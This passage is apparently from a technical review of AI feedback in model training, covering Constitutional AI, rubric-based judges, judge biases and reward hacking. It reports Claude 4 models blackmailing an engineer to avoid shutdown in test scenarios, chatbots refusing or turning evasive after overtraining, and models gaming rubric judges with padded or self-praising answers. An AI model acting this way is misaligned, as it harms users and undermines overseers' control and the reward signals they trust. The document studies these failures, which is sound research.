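Overoptimisation should also occur with AI labels if the objective is the same. Gao and colleagues had in effect already shown this, because a gold reward model produced the labels in their experiments. Bai and colleagues saw it in their chatbots. Overtrained versions responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one chatbot rejected the idea and then assured the user of their worth.

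The chatbot probably learned to add warmth everywhere because the AI labeler often preferred warmer answers when the principles called for kindness. Earlier chatbots trained on human labels developed a similar habit of recommending therapy. To reduce the problem, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers, which changed the labels but not the training objective.

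These observations fit the argument, but they are only examples. Bai and colleagues didn't measure how quality changed with K, so their results can't show whether overoptimisation begins earlier or later with AI labels than with human ones.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label pairs of responses that people had already compared. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a main model against each. All these models started from the smallest version of PaLM 2. Raters compared the two main models' responses with each other and with those of a supervised model.

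| Comparison | Summaries: wins for the first (%) | Helpful dialogue: wins for the first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against supervised model | 71 | 63 |
| Human labels against supervised model | 73 | 64 |
| AI labels against human labels | 50 | 52 |

The differences between human and AI labels were not statistically significant. For harmlessness, raters marked each response separately. They rated 88% of responses from the model trained with AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained with human labels and 64% for the supervised model. But the human labels came from Anthropic's earlier comparisons, collected in the same period as those that had done poorly in the Constitutional AI tests. The two results therefore reflect that collection more than how well people can judge harm.

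The AI judge agreed with human labels on up to 78% of the summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compare this with agreement of 73% to 77% between people, but the comparison favors the judge because they had kept only the summary pairs where the original rater was confident. For dialogue, the best agreement rates were 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. Having the judge reason first raised agreement by a little over one percentage point on each task when the instructions were basic, but made almost no difference for dialogue when they were detailed.

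A less accurate judge was still useful. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of the summary pairs, but raters preferred the main model trained with its labels to the supervised model 68% of the time. This wasn't significantly below the 71% with the large judge. In another experiment, however, the more accurate of two sets of AI labels produced a significantly better main model.

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. During training, a language model assigned a probability to each possible rating of a response, from 1 to 10. They averaged the ratings, weighted by these probabilities, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. For example, if the model gives probabilities of 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the average is 7.1 before rescaling.

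With the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, raters preferred summaries from direct scoring to those from the usual method 60% of the time. Direct scoring also beat the supervised model 66% of the time on helpful dialogue, where the same model served as the judge and the starting main model. The researchers suggest that fitting a reward model loses some of the judge's information, and that the reward model becomes outdated as the main model changes. Direct scoring doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model because it doesn't fit scores to comparisons. But training still raises an average score, so the main model can still learn to produce responses that the judge overrates. Direct scoring also requires running the judge on every response during training.

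### What changes with an AI judge

The most obvious effect of replacing human labels with AI labels is a lower price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs about $1 or more, and an AI comparison less than a cent. At those prices, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost at least $180,000 from people and less than $2,000 from an AI model. People would also need about 6,100 hours if each comparison took two minutes.

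Lower costs let developers rewrite a principle and relabel the whole collection, or keep labelling new responses as the main model changes, which would be impractical with human raters. Bai and colleagues warn that AI labelling also makes it easier to release a system that people have hardly observed. But fewer people would have to spend their working days provoking chatbots into producing harmful text.

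AI judges are also more consistent than human raters. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have a lot of noise and little bias, while AI labels have little noise and a lot of bias. Because a consistent judge repeats its mistakes, a model trained on its labels can learn them very efficiently. The rule understates the bias in human labels, though, since raters often reward length or agreement. Lambert also reports that leading developers still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, even though academic results show that AI labels do as well.

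The judge and the main model may also share errors. If both learned from the same text that a harmful folk remedy is safe, the main model will recommend it and the judge will approve. The judge may also be least reliable when people deliberately try to provoke harm, which is when developers need it most. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites work by Schwinn and colleagues showing that AI judges of harmfulness can perform close to chance in this situation. Constitutional AI uses prompts of this kind for its harmlessness labels.

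Written principles make the intended goal easier to inspect. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) contrasts the explicit values in such principles with the implicit values in a large set of human choices. Developers can also edit the principles. *C3AI* (2025) describes a way to cut Anthropic's 58 published principles to 15 for training. But a label also depends on the judge that applies the principle. Two judges given the principle "choose the less harmful response" can choose differently, and the text doesn't show which response either will choose. In Coyne's account, the principles extend the designers' judgement, while the judge supplies evidence from its pretraining about what the words mean.

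### One general principle or many specific ones

The judge's labels depend more on its pretraining when the principles are less specific. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* by reducing the constitution to roughly one idea, "do what's best for humanity", in nine wordings. For comparison, they wrote specific principles against five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation.

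The researchers tested the reward models on questions with one harmless and one risky answer. The reward models trained with the general principle did nearly as well as the one trained with the specific principles on some traits, but worse on others. They did especially poorly on questions about an AI system's insistence on its own identity, scoring the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. This may be because the connection between that trait and the good of humanity is less clear. The approach worked for these traits only with the largest reward models tested, which had 175 billion parameters. The next largest, with 52 billion, did much worse.

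Kundu and colleagues tested reward models on ordinary harmful content, using 500 comparisons on which four raters had all agreed. A model trained only with the general principle picked the less harmful response more often than one trained on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The researchers then trained chatbots against these reward models. When they added human comparisons of helpfulness, the chatbot trained with the general principle was about as helpful as a standard Constitutional AI chatbot and nearly as harmless, and it expressed less interest in power or survival. Without those comparisons, the chatbot was at its best after about 250 training steps and then became evasive. Raters, who were told to penalise evasion, later gave it lower marks even for harmlessness. Its automatic harm score kept improving over the same period, and by that measure it was the most harmless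 of the three chatbots. This case of overoptimisation with AI labels is better documented than the stock phrases in the original paper.

Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of a general principle is that it leaves the AI model to decide what "best for humanity" means. The answer will depend on culture, language and the period the model's training text comes from. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that any resulting bias may be hard to detect before release. Specific principles give developers finer control over particular harms, but developers have to anticipate those harms. Another limitation is that the experiment measured what chatbots say about wanting power, which may not predict what a more capable system would do.

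### Principles from the public

Bai and colleagues chose their principles informally, for research, and said that a wider group should help develop later versions. Huang, Liao and colleagues tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) with 1,002 US adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates and unsuitable proposals.

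To avoid simply following the majority, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns and multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement with each statement to get its consensus score. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one support a statement. Overall support is 80%, but the consensus score is only 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.48. The researchers would have left this statement out, because their cut-off was about 0.72. They chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own.

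Only about half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model with each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seed.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
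|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

Elo, the rating scale used in chess, amounts to a Bradley-Terry score in different units. A gap of 22 points means raters preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time, a barely statistically significant difference. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When a user asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

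Because only the principles differed, this is good evidence that changing them can change a chatbot's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the public got the behaviour it asked for. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, and decided which proposals were unsuitable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the method as promising and potentially both scalable and democratic, but criticises its reliance on majority rule. The consensus score partly addresses that criticism, although it protects only minorities large and distinct enough for the sorting procedure to identify.

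### Anthropic's constitution in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes a move from a simple list of principles towards teaching the model how to think. The constitution applies to the main, generally available Claude models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it (Anthropic, *Claude's Constitution*, 2026).

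According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude now uses the constitution to produce training material, including documents that help later models learn the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, and responses that fit its values. Claude also ranks possible responses, so Anthropic still uses AI judgements of the kind introduced in 2022. Anthropic says the new constitution is even more central to training than before, but its announcement gives no figures for how much each use contributes.

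*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a scoring system that translates Claude's constitution into separate criteria, each with a weight that developers can adjust. The weights make the trade-offs between principles explicit, whereas with principles drawn at random, the trade-offs result from averaging over the draws.

### Teaching the constitution to the main model

Developers can also train the main model on the constitution without using it to compare responses. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this after Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that most of Anthropic's safety training had used ordinary conversations, so it hadn't prepared the models to act as agents that use tools.

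The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios similar to the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training was even less effective. They believe that this reward model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of what to do in such situations, so the evaluator shared the main model's errors. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

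About 3 million tokens of a very different kind of example worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with the constitution. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, compared with about 1% with it.

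The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately tended to behave better, which suggests they had learned more than how to recite it. But their answers still differed depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, so the training hadn't completely connected the character described in the documents to the models' own answers.

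This kind of training has no comparisons, no score r and no KL-penalised objective, so the argument that only the judge changes doesn't apply to it. The main model learns to predict the next token of the documents and examples, as in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. It can't exploit a reward model's errors at this stage, but it can learn mistakes in the text. Claude wrote or revised much of that text, so errors can still pass from one model to the next.

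Reinforcement learning usually follows, and both approaches then affect the ideal main model, p_ref × exp(r/β) / Z, with teaching the constitution changing p_ref and labels changing r. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but they tested this with tasks chosen to encourage harmless behaviour, where the reward and the constitution should mostly favour the same responses.

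If the reward conflicts with the constitution, the model can learn to follow the reward instead. As with sycophancy, a small advantage in score can make a rare behaviour common when β is low. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating, and they say developers still need to find ways to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

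## Judges that reason and score against rubrics

Developers can't easily notice that a reward conflicts with their principles when the reward is a single number. If a reward model gives one answer 2.3 and another 1.1, the scores don't show whether the first did better because it was accurate or because it was long. Many developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that reads a prompt and one or more responses, writes an assessment, and then gives a score or picks the best one. They often give it a rubric, a list of criteria to check. The training objective is unchanged, but the reward r now comes from the judge's text.

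### Training a judge to write

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained such a judge from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 language model. The judge reads a prompt and one or more responses, writes the principles that matter for that prompt, criticises each response and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10. A short program then extracts the scores from the text and returns them as rewards.

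Training had two stages. In the first, language models wrote several judgements for each prompt in a set where the best response was already known. The researchers discarded judgements that picked the wrong response, along with prompts that every judgement got right, and fine-tuned the judge on the rest. They revealed the best response beforehand for some judgements, but the judge then sometimes skipped the analysis. The second stage used GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the judge scored the best response strictly above all the others and −1 otherwise.

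The judge therefore still learns from recorded preferences and can reproduce their errors. The second stage rewards only the scores, so a judge is not penalized for giving a bad argument for the right verdict.

Across three benchmarks for reward models, the judge averaged 69.9%, while a conventional reward model built from the same Gemma model and trained on compatible data averaged 68.6%. The judge led by 69.0% to 57.9% on RMB, a broader benchmark, but was less accurate on responses to tasks with checkable answers, where it was right 59.8% of the time and the conventional model 66.7%.

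### Asking the judge more than once

A conventional reward model returns the same score each time it reads the same response. A generative one can write a different assessment each time, so developers can combine several. Liu and colleagues added up the scores from up to 32 judgements, shuffling the order of the responses before each one. Adding scores also allows finer distinctions, since one judgement has only ten possible values but the sum of 32 can be any whole number from 32 to 320.

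They also trained a conventional reward model to predict whether a judgement was correct, and tried counting only the half that it rated highest.

| Judgements | Average accuracy, counting all (%) | Average accuracy, counting the higher-rated half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the first eight judgements. Some of it only made up for the randomness from sampling. When the judge always chose its most probable next token, a single judgement scored 69.9%, and 32 sampled judgements beat that by 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter. On RewardBench, adding up 32 judgements worked about as well as a single judgement from a similarly trained judge with 671 billion parameters.

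These results come from benchmarks. The researchers did not train a main model against the judge, leaving that to future work, so these results don't show whether extra judgements make the score harder to exploit.

### Scoring against a rubric

Unlike DeepSeek's judge, which chooses its own principles for each prompt, a rubric-based judge uses criteria written in advance. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, usually with a reference answer as a guide.

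One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric marks the formula and the 150-unit dose as essential, and the reason for the partial dose as important. Other criteria are optional or describe pitfalls.

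A judge can check each criterion separately and mark it 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

r = Σ (weight × mark) / Σ weight

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They worded each pitfall so that a response earns the credit by avoiding it. They also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which lets the judge decide how much each criterion counts.

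### A response that games four criteria

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old baby has a fever. A baby that young with a fever needs to see a doctor the same day. The table shows an invented rubric and two answers. The padded answer explains at length how to look after the baby and says that most fevers pass at home.

| Criterion | Weight | Plain answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
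| Tells the parent to have the baby seen by a doctor today | 40 | Yes | No |
| Asks about other symptoms | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs to watch for | 25 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to keep the baby hydrated | 20 | No | Yes |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 60 |

The padded answer leaves out the most important advice but still scores higher, because the three easy criteria together carry more weight than the vital one. If GRPO compared only these two answers, it would turn the five-point gap into advantages of 1 and −1, the same as for a fifty-point gap. If the padded answer mentioned near the end that doctors can help worried parents, a judge might wrongly mark the first criterion as met and give the answer a score of 100.

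*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping related criteria and awarding a group's weight only if the response meets every criterion in it. Here, the first two criteria could form a group about urgency and the last two a group about home care. The plain answer would keep its 55 points and the padded one would fall to 45. But an answer that only told the parent to see a doctor today would drop from 40 to zero, so the scores depend on how developers group the criteria.

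### Results of training with rubrics

OpenAI used an early form of rubric to teach chatbots when to refuse. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contained a short apology or judgemental language. They multiplied the probability of each "yes" by a weight and added the total to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To set the weights, they generated good and bad responses to each prompt and minimised

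max(0, 1 + r(worse) − r(better))

which is zero once the better response leads by at least a point. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the wording of the questions.

Human evaluators found that the resulting chatbot avoided disallowed content 97.3% of the time and refused 3.0% of acceptable requests. A chatbot trained with human safety comparisons avoided all disallowed content but refused about 15% of acceptable requests. On a measure that combines the two goals, the first chatbot scored 97.1 and the second 91.7. The human comparisons at first included too few examples of needless refusals ranked low, and the chatbot trained on them refused every acceptable request in the test. Applying the rules required a capable grader, since the largest one answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and the smallest 43.8%. *AutoRule* (2025) similarly adds the share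 of rules a response satisfies to a reward model's score.

Gunjal and colleagues applied rubrics to a much wider range of questions. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. HealthBench is a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score (%) |
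|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9 |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by an AI model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by an AI model from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

A reference answer helped about as much as a rubric, and using both worked best. Leaving pitfalls out of the rubrics made no difference in a related test, perhaps because an AI model can't easily predict which mistakes another will make. In the main experiments, rubrics outperformed overall ratings by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, judged the HealthBench answers in both training and testing, so the GPQA result is better evidence that the trained model really improved.

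*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reported the same difference between kinds of test in 2026. Ordinary rubric training gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model its biggest gains on tests of writing and research questions. On the two multiple-choice tests, the model gained 3.6 points in science and lost 2.6 in medicine. Its average on all seven benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 45.6. Training with grouped criteria raised the average to 46.9, and supervised fine-tuning on ready-made answers raised it to 45.0.

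### Mistakes that judges make

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave 15 AI judges pairs of answers, one of them known to be better. They changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and measured how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the original prompt again. Swapping the order changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 more for two older OpenAI models.

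Some models still show order effects. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost none in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a small Qwen model's results were about 19 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a research design with a version containing a planted flaw, and often chose the sound design in only one of the two orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 did this, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could recognise a flaw that it missed when the order changed. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reversing the order of the two sides' arguments changed many verdicts in legal cases. These studies used slightly older models and harder material than the first test did, and either could explain the difference.

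Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels a consistent preference for one position, but requires twice as many judgments. It also shows which verdicts change with the order. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), these verdicts matched the correct answer 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for stable ones. How developers read the verdict also affects how often it changes. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) looked at 924 pairs where the judge didn't begin its answer with a verdict. When they took the verdict from the probabilities of the first token, a method similar to the one in Constitutional AI, it changed with the order on 89.7% of these pairs. Letting the judge finish writing reduced this to 47.5%.

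Scoring one response at a time avoids order effects, but the response itself can still sway the judge, and not always in the direction earlier research would suggest. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while all five language models from 2026 marked them down, even when the padded answer was better. Subtracting points for length would make the newer models' bias worse.

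Tone and citations had large effects on newer judges too. The clearest figures come from eight typed decision models, most of them language models adapted to return probabilities without writing text. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Adding an invented citation to the better answer reduced accuracy from 66% to 41%, and adding one to the worse answer raised it to 81%. The 2026 language models were also biased in these tests. Some of these effects may not be bias, however, because an emotional rewrite may make an answer less clear, and a judge may be right to penalize an implausible citation. These cues matter for training because the main model controls its own tone, length and citations, but not the order in which a judge reads the answers.

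Judges can also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria a program could check. GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming criteria correctly, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as met in its own code as in an unrelated model's. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

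Some apparent self-preference may come from a judge's limited ability. A model that can't solve a hard problem may also fail to notice that its solution is wrong, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recommends comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats those of an equally capable model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies writing style as one factor in the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. It used a task where models selected items instead of writing text, and self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had made it.

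### When rubric scores rise and quality falls

A main model trained against a judge can learn to exploit such mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) cite work from 2025 in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. The researchers also measured how this kind of problem grows during training. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b, and had three leading models from different companies mark the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three other judges rejected.

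| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. In about a third of the wrongly credited criteria, the response met only one of two requirements. In about a fifth, it covered the right general topic but didn't make the specific claim required. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the kinds of mistakes were similar.

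A more accurate judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. When the three leading models judged medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with that judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for accuracy and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded correctness or leaving things out.

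*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the usual HealthBench criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria agreed by doctors, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers had become four times as long, but shortening them by 42% didn't help. Raising the KL penalty helped only when the penalty was high enough to stop the model from learning. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method, which also cancels a group's credit when an answer has a serious fault such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8, still well below the 54.1 the model scored before training.

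Both studies also used AI judges for their independent measures, and these judges don't always agree. When two judges compared science answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and the other 90%. For writing, both nearly always preferred the trained model. The evidence of harm is therefore strongest in medicine, where several measures agree.

The effect of scale on this problem is less clear. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the share of wrongly credited criteria rose by about 25 percentage points whether the main model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. But they tested only three main models and two judges, which is too few to fit curves like the ones Gao and colleagues fitted for conventional reward models.

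Researchers have proposed several remedies. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some parts of a rubric score fall while the total rises, and they suggest comparing responses on each part separately. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing as the main model trains. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training starts.

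### What readable criteria are worth

Written criteria make some errors easier to find. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort more than 53,000 mistakes by type because each one belonged to a criterion and came with the judge's explanation. Developers can also test a rubric before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the effects of editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Training a main model on that reward would therefore encourage it to mention items without discussing them much more than to keep the most important advice.

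However, reading the criteria one by one wouldn't have revealed this problem, because each can be sensible on its own. The fault lies in how they combine and in what nobody thought to include. Listing the facts an answer should contain is fairly easy, but an answer can mislead in far more ways than anyone can list.

Judgements also cost money. A training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scores 64 × 8 × 300 = 153,600 responses. Lukassen and colleagues paid about $1.50 per 1,000 judgements for a typical 2026 language model, so judging every response once would cost about $230. Checking ten criteria separately would cost about $2,300, and using 32 judgements per response about $7,400. These figures are rough because the prices are for comparing two answers rather than scoring one. A typical typed decision model would reduce the $230 to about $6, but these models were more easily biased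 than the 2026 language models and don't write explanations that developers could check. Developers also have a financial reason to use weaker judges, which are easier to exploit.

### Where a program can check the answer

When a program can test a criterion, it is usually a better choice than a judge. Pombal and colleagues asked 12 language models to check whether responses followed simple instructions, such as using no commas, and the models were right between 81% and 91% of the time. A few lines of code can check for commas without error. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an automatic check is a rubric with a single criterion, so developers can also use programs for some criteria and a judge for the rest.

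Tone and flattery don't affect automatic checks of mathematics, code and formatting, but these checks measure very little. In their survey, Wang and colleagues note that a check on the final answer doesn't cover how the model reached it, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same score as a valid proof.

A program can't replace the judge for some requests, such as a condolence letter, and for others it can check only part of the answer. In the bicarbonate example, a program can confirm that the formula gives 780 units and that the recommended dose is about 150, but it can't check whether the explanation is clear enough to stop someone from giving all 780 units.
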